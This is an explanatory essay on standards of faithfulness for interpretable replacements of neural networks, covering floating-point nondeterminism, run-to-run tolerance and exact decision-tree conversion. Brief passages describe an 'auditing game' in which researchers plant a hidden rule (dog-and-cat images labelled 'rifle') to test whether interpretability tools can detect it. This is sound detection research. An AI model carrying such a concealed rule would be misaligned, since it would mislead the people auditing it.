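# When an interpretable model replaces a neural network: what "faithful" should mean

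## The 2019 question and the terms needed to answer it

A neural network is a computer program produced by training rather than written line by line. Training adjusts its weights, often millions or billions of numbers, until the program gives good answers, but people can learn very little from the finished weights about how it reaches those answers. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Some of them hope to turn a trained network (the original network) into a model or program that people can read and that can run in its place. Such a model or program is an interpretable replacement, whether it replaces the whole network or only part of it.

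A replacement of this kind is useful only if what people learn by reading it also holds for the original. Researchers call such a replacement faithful, but they have used the word for different standards. The strictest is that the two models give identical outputs, bit for bit. A looser standard is that they behave the same for all practical purposes, and a still looser one is only that they get the same share of answers right. A replacement can meet the third standard and fail the other two, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless its author says which standard was used.

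### The exchange

On 1 November 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger posted *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum (evhub, 2019). The post described how Olah thought about interpretability, which the Clarity team he led at OpenAI was then working on. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, and Olah commented underneath that it was "pretty accurate".

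Olah believed that very strong interpretability was possible, which by Hubinger's account set him apart from many people in AI safety. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions for a machine, and Olah imagined something like the reverse, turning a trained network back into code that people understand. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the code might be gigantic, perhaps as large as the whole Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, millions of lines long), but it would be faithful to the model. He thought this was possible because networks seem to learn meaningful features, and with enough work people could understand them all, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. He contrasted this with the many interpretability methods that approximate what a network does in particular cases.

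Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the forum, asked whether "faithful" here meant "100% identical in terms of I/O" (inputs and outputs) or something closer to capturing all the important elements. He wrote that neural networks are continuous, while code like the Linux kernel is discrete because it either takes a branch or doesn't. An exact match therefore looked impossible to him, and he was not sure how the looser kind could work either. He also asked whether someone could test the idea by reverse-compiling a toy network of, say, 100 neurons that solves a toy problem.

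Gabriel Goh, a member of the Clarity team, replied after discussing his answer with Olah, though he did not claim to speak for him. Goh wrote that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. Full determinism of inputs and outputs is nearly impossible for a neural network because computers round fractions in floating-point arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the last digits. The team was interested in "effectively identical IO". Goh's working definition was that an interpretable network can act as a drop-in replacement for the original "with no impact on final accuracy", where "drop-in" means that nothing else in the system has to change.

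Goh said this permits researchers to round weights up or down and to ablate (remove) weights that have no effect on final accuracy. He added that the team was not interested in building interpretable approximations of the original. He answered the worry about continuity by saying that the readable code could be numerical code, which people can understand perfectly well. His example was SIFT, a hand-designed procedure that finds distinctive points in an image through a series of numerical steps. As for the toy test, the team was already working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model".

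Goh could also have answered Wei Dai's first worry by pointing out that a network on a digital computer is itself discrete. The machine stores every weight and signal in a fixed number of bits, and only the mathematical idealisation of the network is continuous. A long enough program could copy the arithmetic step for step, so an exact match is possible in principle. Goh's remark about floating-point arithmetic raises a separate doubt about whether the original has one exact output to match.

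The definition is the weaker part of Goh's reply. He wanted effectively identical outputs but defined this as unchanged accuracy, which is a different condition. Accuracy is the share of inputs a model answers correctly, so two models can have the same accuracy while getting different inputs right or giving different wrong answers. Goh's exclusion of approximations has the same problem. Rounding or removing a weight is also an approximation, and only the accuracy test in his reply separates these permitted changes from the approximations he did not want. A crude imitation of the network would also qualify if it happened to score as well. Goh seems unlikely to have accepted one, so he probably had more in mind than the definition states.

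The same post describes the Clarity team's "auditing game", in which one researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher then has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Suppose the second researcher builds a readable replacement that lacks the rule about dogs and cats. If no photograph in the test set contains both animals, the replacement can score exactly as well as the altered network. It would then meet Goh's definition even though it omits the alteration that the audit was meant to find.

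### One small classifier, six comparisons

Take a small network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For each photograph it produces three logits, the raw scores for the possible answers. For one photograph these are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for fox. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

```
p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))
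```

This gives about 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. The network's answer is cat, which has the highest score. Now suppose someone builds a replacement and wants to know how well it matches the network.

The strictest standard is bitwise identity, which requires two models' outputs to agree in every stored binary digit. In the common 32-bit format, the next number above 2.0 is about 2.0000002, so a replacement that gave this score for cat would fail if the original gave 2.0.

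Logits are compared as numbers, usually with some tolerance. Their format doesn't matter, because 2.0 is the same number in 16-bit and 32-bit formats even though the stored bits differ.

At the level of probabilities a little more freedom appears, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Scores of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0 give the same three probabilities as 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. The usual measure of distance at this level is the KL divergence. With *p* for the original's probabilities and *q* for the replacement's, it is

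```
KL(p, q) = sum over all answers i of  p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)
```

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It grows large when the replacement gives very little probability to an answer that is likely under the original. A replacement with logits of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 has probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and its KL divergence from the original on this photograph is about 0.06.

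Both models still answer "cat". The share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong, is their agreement rate, which many papers call fidelity. It differs from accuracy because it needs no correct answers to compare with. Suppose that over ten photographs the original gets only the last two wrong and the replacement only the first two. Each has an accuracy of 80 percent, yet they agree on just six photographs. The other four are flips, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when one model replaces the other. (If both models misjudge a fox, and one answers "cat" and the other "dog", they disagree without a flip.)

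For exact matches on the same inputs, and with the same rule for breaking ties, these levels form a chain:

```
same bits → same logits → same probabilities → same answers → same accuracy
```

None of the arrows can be reversed, as the examples above show. Goh's definition is at the right-hand end of the chain, while the phrase "effectively identical IO" suggests a position further left.

The word "effectively" also causes a difficulty, because the chain is reliable only for exact matches. For example, the original might give a photograph cat 0.41 and dog 0.40, while the replacement gives cat 0.40 and dog 0.41, with fox at 0.19 in both. The KL divergence is about 0.00025, far below the 0.06 of the earlier example, but this time the answer changes. Closeness guarantees the same answer only where the original has a clear favourite. If no logit moves by more than *e*, the answer stays the same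 as long as the original's top two logits are more than 2*e* apart. A replacement can therefore be very close on average and still change the answers on borderline inputs.

"Drop-in" is similarly ambiguous, because how closely a replacement must match the original depends on which outputs the rest of the system uses. If a photo archive sends every photograph with a top probability below 0.6 to a human sorter, the original model's 0.67 for the first photograph means the archive files it automatically. The replacement gives the same label a probability of 0.51, so the archive sends the photograph to a person. An archive that used only the labels would handle the photograph the same way with either model.

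The sixth comparison is between the models' mechanisms, the intermediate steps each takes from input to output. Suppose the score for cat depends on two measurements, *a* for pointed ears and *b* for whiskers. One model computes 3 × (*a* + *b*) and the other computes 3*a* + 3*b*. In exact arithmetic the scores always match, but the first model has an intermediate value, *a* + *b*, that the second never computes. Models that take the same steps produce the same outputs, apart from rounding, but even an exact match between outputs does not establish that the steps are the same, so mechanism does not belong in the chain.

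All of these comparisons need a domain, the set or distribution of inputs on which the two models are compared. Input-output equivalence means the same output for every input in a stated set, so the claim is empty without the set. Checking every possible input is usually impossible, since even a ten-by-ten grid of black or white dots has about 10<sup>30</sup> versions. A researcher must either prove the match from the structure of the two models or test a sample and accept that the result covers only inputs of that kind. Accuracy restricts the domain further, to inputs for which somebody knows the correct answer. Goh named no domain, but he presumably meant the network's ordinary test set. That is a reasonable choice for an engineer who wants the system to keep working, but a poor one for an auditor looking for a rifle rule.

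### The same behaviour by another route

Cognitive scientists met this problem decades earlier, when comparing computer simulations with the human minds they modeled. *Mind Body World* (Dawson, 2013) describes two kinds of equivalence that they distinguished. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. Because infinitely many algorithms can compute any one function, a weakly equivalent simulation may produce the right outputs with a different algorithm from the mind's. Strong equivalence, which Dawson takes from Zenon Pylyshyn (1984), requires the same function, the same algorithm and the same architecture, the basic machinery that carries out the algorithm.

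Early conversation programs show how much the two can differ. ELIZA, from 1966, persuaded some of its users that it understood them, though it only cut up their sentences and put the pieces into ready-made templates. In a more formal test, forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with real patients and with PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. This result is evidence of weak equivalence at most, and only for typed interviews.

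To identify the algorithm, researchers looked for traces of the intermediate steps. In 1972 work that Dawson describes, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people think aloud while solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a sum in which each letter stands for a digit. One person took twenty minutes and spoke 2,186 words, which Newell and Simon turned into a graph of 238 states of knowledge. They then wrote a program of 14 rules whose behaviour accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the graph. So a comparison of methods can also be a matter of degree.

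Olah's project does not need full strong equivalence, since translating a network into readable code deliberately changes its basic operations. The requirement that the replacement use the same algorithm is harder to drop, because an auditor wants to know what the original will do on untested inputs, and matching outputs on tested inputs are weak evidence of that. If the replacement follows the same steps as the original, the auditor has better reason to expect their outputs to keep matching.

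A further question is whether anyone can show that two systems share an algorithm. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, an article about models of human cognition, argues that the evidence available to cognitive scientists cannot favour one such model over a rival unless the model's states correspond to types of brain state. Interpretability researchers have one advantage, which is that they can read and change every intermediate value in a network. They still have to show which values correspond to which steps in the readable code, and the field has not settled what would count as success. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that there is still "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". They instead ask when two models share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to write it down first. They treat two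 interpretations as equivalent if all of their possible implementations are equivalent.

### Faithfulness by degrees

Research on language processing has an idea similar to Goh's spectrum. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Their survey of the field found that many evaluations assume, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this assumption without defending it, and the distinction between weak and strong equivalence shows that half of it is wrong. Different predictions do indicate different processes (rounding aside), but models can also reach the same predictions by different processes. A low agreement rate is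 therefore evidence against a replacement, but a high rate doesn't establish that it uses the same process as the network.

In a guideline that bears directly on Goh's definition, they argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers supplied by people, because an interpretation should account for a model's mistakes just as well as its successes. Accuracy is measured against such answers. A replacement that corrected some of the original's errors would become more accurate but less faithful, and an auditor would no longer see those errors.

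Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They reason that an interpretation is an approximation, so it loses information and must depart from the model on some inputs. Critics can then always find a counterexample, and every method fails a yes-or-no test. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness in two ways instead. The first is by model and task, since a method may be good enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. The second is by region of the input space, since an interpretation may be trustworthy for some inputs but not for others.

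Their argument is strongest against short explanations. Code the size of the Linux kernel need not lose information in the same way, and Olah's hope depended on accepting code that large. But a graded standard would be useful even there, if someone could say how small a difference must be to be ignored. One possible threshold, based on Goh's point about floating-point arithmetic, is how much the original network's outputs differ when it is run twice on the same input.

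## How far a network agrees with itself when it is run twice

Large networks often give different outputs when run twice on the same input. If they didn't, their run-to-run disagreement would be zero and couldn't be used to justify any difference between a network and its replacement. A language model, for example, can write different texts from the same weights and the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, because chatbots normally pick each token (a word or piece of a word) with some randomness. But the texts can also differ under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

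### From a rounded sum to a different text

The cause is the rounding that Goh mentioned. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after each addition. As a result, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*), though the two are equal on paper. Mathematicians call such arithmetic non-associative.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The format is BF16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run. BF16 has so few digits that the next number after 1.0 is 1.0078125, and the computer rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two. The order of addition then decides the result:

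```
(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0   →   0.0043 + 1.0   →   1.0078125
(0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027   →   1.0 + 0.0027   →   1.0
```

The exact sum is 1.0043. In the first line, the two small numbers add up to just over half the gap, so the total rounds up. In the second line, each is too small on its own to change the total from 1.0. In FP32, the common 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these three numbers. Yuan and colleagues also list a sum (0.1, −0.1 and 0.2) whose result depends on the order in both formats, so extra digits reduce the problem but don't remove it.

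A network computes most of its internal values by adding up long lists of products. Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the order of the additions depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Different types of GPU often run different kernels, and a job split over four GPUs combines its partial results differently from a job split over two. The order can also change with the batch size, the number of inputs processed together.

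These small differences travel through the network's layers and reach the logits. They usually have no visible effect, because the top token is well ahead of the second. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in generated texts. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but at about 1 percent of positions it was below 0.1. In BF16, switching GPU types typically changed the gap by about 0.06, which is enough to reverse some of these near-ties. Yuan and colleagues show one such reversal, in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but 46.64 and 46.65 percent in another.

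After one token has changed, the model is continuing a different text, so everything that follows can change as well. Long outputs are therefore much more fragile than short ones. If each token has an independent chance *p* of changing, the chance that two texts of *L* tokens differ somewhere is

```
1 − (1 − p)^L
```

If *p* is 0.1 percent, about 10 percent of 100-token texts will differ, as will about 63 percent of 1,000-token texts and almost all 10,000-token texts. Real changes are not quite independent, because some passages contain more near-ties than others. Cooper and colleagues still used this formula to predict how often texts would diverge in 18 combinations of model, test and method, and the predicted rate was typically about one and a half times the measured rate. An image classifier of the kind Goh's team was studying makes only one choice per picture, so the same *p* would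 change about one answer in a thousand.

### How much the test scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured what this does to test results. They took four models with 7 or 8 billion weights each, two of which were "reasoning" models that write out long working before they answer. Each model attempted five sets of mathematics and programming problems under greedy decoding. The researchers repeated every test in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the results on the two mathematics sets were:

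| Test | Format | Problems whose output differed between configurations | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (30 problems) | BF16 | 100% | 9.15 points |
| AIME'24 (30 problems) | FP32 | 0% | 0 |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | BF16 | 99.6% | 1.04 points |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | FP32 | 5.8% | 0.12 points |

(The 5.8 percent comes from the paper's appendix; its main text has 2.2 percent.)

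A standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the competition paper has only 30, each worth 3.33 points. On MATH500 the standard deviation was about one point, or five problems out of 500.

The MATH500 result is more relevant to Goh's definition. Nearly every output changed in at least one configuration, but accuracy moved by only about a point, presumably because most of the changed outputs still reached the same answer, or one that was equally right or wrong. The original network therefore comes close to passing an accuracy test against itself, but it fails Goh's condition of "no impact on final accuracy" if that is taken literally, because moving it to another machine changes its accuracy slightly.

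Even with FP32, 24 percent of the same model's outputs still differed on the hardest set of programming problems. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of outputs diverged in their tests.

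### Making the bits match

Using more digits makes a changed token less likely but doesn't rule it out. Engineers could instead keep the additions in the same order on every run, but to do that they have to know what changes the order. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes to how a GPU schedules its threads, the many strands of work it carries out at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the real cause.

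Thinking Machines' engineers repeated one matrix multiplication in BF16 a thousand times on the same GPU and got the same bits every time. Some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, so their results can differ between runs. According to the company, generating text with a language model requires none of these operations, because programmers have found ways to fix the order with little loss of speed.

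The same request can get different answers because the size of the batch varies. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes from moment to moment. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can add up a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, lets several cores work on them and then combines the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the answer. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give exactly the same answers, but a user controls only one request in the set, so the answer may change for no apparent reason.

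The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which computes exactly the same result for an input however many others share its batch. To test this, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times under greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different texts. They first differed at token 103, where 992 of the thousand runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all thousand texts were the same.

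The new kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with the new kernels. An improved kernel for attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the text, cut the time to 42 seconds. The engineers had made little effort to optimise the code, so the slowdown may shrink.

Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same bits on another type of GPU. ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, addresses this for the linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's arithmetic. It sets the order of additions from the matrix dimensions alone and avoids the GPU's specialised matrix units, which are fast but round differently from one chip generation to the next. In a test of seven multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, ReproFuse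 produced bitwise identical outputs on all three GPUs for every multiplication, while LayerCast did so for none.

Cooper and colleagues then compared whole texts, using three models and four sets of problems. With ordinary BF16, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, at most 0.51 percent did. With ReproFuse, all texts matched in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, one text differed, but its final answer stayed the same. They traced this difference to the attention kernel in the network's first layer.

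ReproFuse does not change attention, normalisation (which rescales the network's internal values) or the step that selects the token. The researchers tested it only on single GPUs from one manufacturer, and its batch invariance holds only for batches of up to 64. It ran faster than LayerCast in every test. But because it does not use the specialised matrix units, its multiplications took about 2.4 times as long as they would on those units at the sizes typical of text generation.

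Extra precision alone never quite eliminates changed tokens, because near-ties exist at every scale. About one position in 10,000 has a gap below 0.001. Reducing the rounding noise tenfold reduces the number of changed tokens about tenfold, but Cooper and colleagues found no noise level below which changes stop.

They also found a source of disagreement unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the model's input changes if a test runs past midnight. This alone made up to 37.6 percent of prompts diverge that would otherwise have matched. Anyone who measures run-to-run disagreement has to check first that the runs had the same input.

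### Repeatable is not the same as equal

People can now make a language model repeat itself exactly on fixed hardware and software if they accept slower running, and ReproFuse comes close to the same result across three types of GPU. Goh's premise that floating-point arithmetic makes full determinism nearly impossible is therefore too strong as a claim about the original network. It may have been closer to the truth in 2019, since, according to Thinking Machines, software libraries adopted repeatable methods of addition over time.

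His conclusion still holds for readable replacements, but for a different reason. A replacement will usually have another structure than the original, so it will do its arithmetic in another order. Two models that are equal on paper can then differ in their last digits, as can happen with a network and a decision tree built to be its exact equivalent. The two formulas for the cat score in the previous section, 3 × (*a* + *b*) and 3*a* + 3*b*, are enough to show it. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, *a* is 3.36 and *b* is 0.02:

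```
3 × (3.36 + 0.02)     →   3 × 3.38      =  10.14   →   10.1
3 × 3.36 + 3 × 0.02   →   10.1 + 0.06   =  10.16   →   10.2
```

Each calculation gives the same result every time it is run, but the two results always differ. Batch-invariant kernels would not help here, because they only make each model's own output repeatable.

A replacement that copied every rounding step would match the original bit for bit, but its readers would have to work through details of GPU arithmetic that have nothing to do with how the network recognises a cat. It is therefore reasonable to allow some mismatch in any replacement meant for people to read, but it is hard to say how much.

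### Run-to-run disagreement as a tolerance

There is a good case for using the original network's disagreement with itself across runs as the standard for a replacement. People who rely on the network already accept that disagreement, and it seems unfair to ask a replacement to match the network more closely than the network matches itself. Researchers can also measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend.

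The main problem is that the amount of disagreement depends on how someone runs the network. It is zero with batch-invariant kernels on one machine, so almost no readable replacement could pass, but it can be large enough with BF16 and a mixture of machines that a poor one might. Whether the same replacement counted as faithful would therefore depend on hardware and number format, which have nothing to do with the replacement.

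Yuan and colleagues' figures show how variation between runs could hide a real loss. Suppose someone replaces part of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the new version solves two fewer AIME'24 problems, a loss of 6.7 points. In BF16 this is less than one standard deviation of the original's own scores, so a researcher who ran each version once could easily mistake the loss for noise. In FP32 the original got the same score in all 12 configurations, so the same loss would be visible immediately. Averaging many runs or using a test with more than AIME's 30 problems would also help. A result within the noise shows only that this test could not distinguish the two models.

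Comparing whole texts is also a poor test. If nearly every output of the original differs between configurations, a good replacement and a bad one will both diverge from it nearly every time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing individual tokens. The method is for checking whether a company that runs language models for others is using the model it advertises or a cheaper version, which an exact rerun cannot settle when the two sides have different GPUs. In the main version, a checker feeds the company's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have picked at each position with the same random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. If the company's token is the same, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is the amount by which that token trails the copy's choice. The checker then averages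 the scores over many tokens.

The trusted copy always reads the company's text, so a mismatch at one token does not affect later tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched. If two runs each generated their own text, with an independent 98 percent chance of agreement at each token, they would produce the same 1,000-token text about twice in a billion attempts. A comparison of an interpretable replacement with its original could also have both models read one fixed text.

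The method can be very sensitive. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models tested, 300 tokens from a version that stores its weights in only 4 bits scored worse than 300 tokens from honest runs in more than 99.9 percent of comparisons.

For smaller changes, the result depended on how much variation the researchers counted as honest. In one test they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, from 1.0 to 1.1. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, the *DiFR* score detected the change with a few thousand tokens. When the researchers pooled honest runs from two GPU types and allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the score did no better than chance even with 10,000 tokens. The failure was partly due to the choice of score, since a simpler measure of how improbable the tokens were did detect the change. The wider baseline also mattered,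 since the *DiFR* score had worked without it.

Changing the software had an even larger effect. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unaltered weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B in a HuggingFace library, the average score was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version in the usual software. A tolerance wide enough to cover both libraries would therefore, on average, have covered the 4-bit version too. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, changing the library made almost no difference. Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main comparison and wrote that users must decide which differences to accept. Anyone judging a replacement will also have to decide this, even after measuring the noise.

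A tolerance set on logits would at least be more stable than one set on texts or scores. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying batches of other prompts, using four models in BF16 and four types of processor. The noise was of similar size for all the models and processors. The logits varied by about the same amount whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. The softmax causes this difference. With two candidate tokens, raising one logit by 0.06 moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.515, but 0.99 only to about 0.9906.

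So a limit on logit differences would mean roughly the same thing for different models, whereas the share of changed texts also depends on how long the texts are and how often the most likely tokens are nearly tied. Researchers would still have to measure the noise in their own set-up. Fu and colleagues found that noise increased with batch size, while Yuan and colleagues found smaller batches less stable, and it isn't clear why their results differ.

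Even a well-chosen limit on the average disagreement barely constrains where the differences fall. Rounding noise changes answers mainly where the original network's top two answers were nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found a median gap of 0.125 between the top two logits at the first token where two GPUs running in BF16 differed, compared with typical gaps of 4 or more elsewhere. A replacement's errors need not follow this pattern. In the auditing game, the replacement without the rifle rule might have a tiny average disagreement with the altered network, but on a photograph with both a dog and a cat, the network could score "rifle" far above any other label. Rounding could hardly explain that disagreement, so one such photograph would be enough to expose the omission.

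## Converting a network exactly into a decision tree

In theory, code that branches can exactly reproduce a large and common class of continuous neural networks, though Wei Dai doubted in 2019 that it could match a continuous network exactly. The networks in this class consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. A unit is on when its result is positive and off when it is negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network computes one linear formula, a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant.

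A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show this:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)
```

Up to *x* = 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, so the output is *x*. Above 1 both are on, and the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is always 1. The following program therefore computes the same function:

```
if x ≤ 0:         output 0
else if x ≤ 1:    output x
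else:             output 1
```

This is a small decision tree that finds the region containing the input and applies that region's formula. The program branches, but its output is continuous because neighbouring formulas agree where they meet. The two formulas that meet at *x* = 0 both give 0 there, and the two that meet at *x* = 1 both give 1. So the contrast between continuous networks and discrete code, which worried Wei Dai, is not an obstacle here.

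The tree for a larger network tests one unit at a time. A first-layer unit is on when the input meets a linear condition. Once a path through the tree has tested every first-layer unit, that layer's output is a linear formula in the input, so the test for each second-layer unit is also a linear condition on the original input. The path continues through all the layers and ends at a leaf, which holds the formula for the network's output on the inputs that reach it.

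*Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) describes two earlier versions of this conversion. In 2018, Chu and colleagues split ReLU networks into their linear pieces. In 2022, Aytekin stored the pieces in a tree equivalent to the network and extended the method to convolutional and recurrent networks. The method requires units whose responses are piecewise linear. Most language models contain curved operations, such as the softmax in attention, so no finite tree of linear formulas can match them exactly.

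### How large the tree can get

Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a boundary. This boundary is a point with one input, a line with two, and a plane with three. In a network with one hidden layer, the number of regions is the number of pieces these boundaries cut the input space into.

Suppose *n* − 1 boundaries are already in place and someone adds another. The older boundaries cut the new one into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Since the new boundary has one dimension fewer than the space, the largest possible number of regions *R* for *n* units and *d* inputs follows the rule

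```
R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)
```

which leads to

```
R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)
```

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units out of *n*. For the two-unit example this gives 1 + 2 = 3, as it should. For 100 units and 10 inputs it gives about 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 19 trillion regions. The network itself needs only 1,201 numbers if it has a single output.

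This is a maximum, and trained networks usually have far fewer regions. Schlüter cites 2019 research which found that the number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows, on average, only in proportion to the number of units. But reading 19 trillion leaves at one per second would take more than 600,000 years, so a tree with far fewer leaves could still be unreadable.

Olah accepted that readable code might be gigantic, and his comparison was the Linux kernel. If the kernel has 30 million lines, a tree with 19 trillion leaves is more than 600,000 times as long. Length is probably not the main difficulty, though, because a much shorter exact program exists for the same network:

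```
total = c
for each unit i:
    s = (weights of unit i) · x + b_i
    if s > 0:  add v_i × s to total
```

Written out unit by unit, the network becomes a program of a few hundred lines. The program matches the network exactly on paper, but nobody would call it an explanation, because it only restates the network in another notation. Programmers can understand the Linux kernel because other programmers divided it into named functions, each with a purpose, and a reader who has understood a function once can rely on that understanding wherever the code uses it. Olah expected that networks could be understood in a similar way because he thought that they learn meaningful features. The short program would be readable if its hundred units had recognisable meanings. The tree makes it harder to find out whether they do, because it spreads each unit's contribution over a vast number of leaves.

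A single leaf can still be informative when the inputs mean something to people. For example, if the inputs are age and income, a leaf might show that each extra year of age raises the score by 0.2 within a certain range. A leaf is much harder to interpret when the inputs are pixels, because it is a list of hundreds of weights.

### An exact tree for forty units

Much of Schlüter's work went into keeping exact trees small. The two units in the example have four combinations of on and off, but one is impossible because *x* cannot be both at most 0 and greater than 1. Larger networks have many impossible combinations. Schlüter's software looks for them with linear programming, a standard method for determining whether any input satisfies a set of linear conditions, and removes each dead branch, meaning one that no input can reach. It does this while the tree is still growing, because every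 later unit could otherwise double the size of a dead branch. In experiments with 3,000 small networks trained on six datasets, Schlüter found dead branches in every architecture, and more of them in deeper layers.

Schlüter's most detailed example uses the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. He trained a network with four hidden layers of ten ReLU units each, which got 83.5 percent of the test cases right. The forty units have about a trillion on-off combinations. Schlüter fixed the person's recorded sex and kept each of the six numerical inputs within one standard deviation of its average. With these limits, the exact tree had 81,803 nodes for men and 10,789 for women.

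He then subtracted one tree from the other. The result has 808,713 nodes and marks every region within the limits where changing only the recorded sex changes the prediction. Changing this entry changed the prediction for about 13 percent of the people in the test set. Exact conversion has an advantage for auditors here, because an accuracy score could not have located these regions and a sample of test cases would have found only some of them.

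It is less clear that anyone can read the result. People do not understand 81,803 nodes by reading them, even though Schlüter writes that decision trees are one of only three kinds of model that researchers generally consider comprehensible. He mostly presents two-dimensional slices instead, fixing all inputs but two and drawing the regions as a coloured map. One slice plots age against weekly working hours, with the remaining inputs taken from a real test case. The prediction depended on sex in 72 percent of that slice's area.

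For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, Schlüter used only slices. The network had 45 hidden units, about as many as before, but the pictures have 784 pixels, so a two-dimensional slice shows only a tiny part of the input space. The complete trees are better suited to another program, which can search them for the answer to a precise question. He acknowledges that his approach works best for small networks and that readers with little prior knowledge would need further abstraction and visualisation.

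People interested in particular inputs can also compute the tree one leaf at a time. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes how to do this for networks that predict biological traits or place cells on a map according to their gene activity. The researchers calculate how strongly each output responds to each input at one point. If the network has only ReLU units and no added constants, these numbers form a linear formula that reproduces the output at that point almost to the last digit. For a given cell, the researchers can see which genes determined its place on the map.

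Banning constants limits what the network can compute. Doubling the input of such a network always doubles the output, so it cannot reproduce the two-unit example, which gives 1 for both *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. Arcadia Science reports no loss of performance from its restrictions, though the same may not hold for other tasks. The company acknowledges that the method leaves "a large collection of linear models" to interpret.

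The idea also extends to language models, but there the formula holds only at the input used to calculate it. An exact match at one input is weak evidence, because infinitely many linear formulas would also match the model there.

### Restricting the network before training

Engineers can avoid the enormous tree if they are free to choose the network. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues build a network from small filters that each take at most nine yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. Nine such inputs have only 512 combinations, so after training, a program can run each filter on all of them, however complicated the arithmetic inside it. The program records the outputs in a truth table and condenses the table into a logical rule. The final prediction depends on a weighted sum of the rules that apply.

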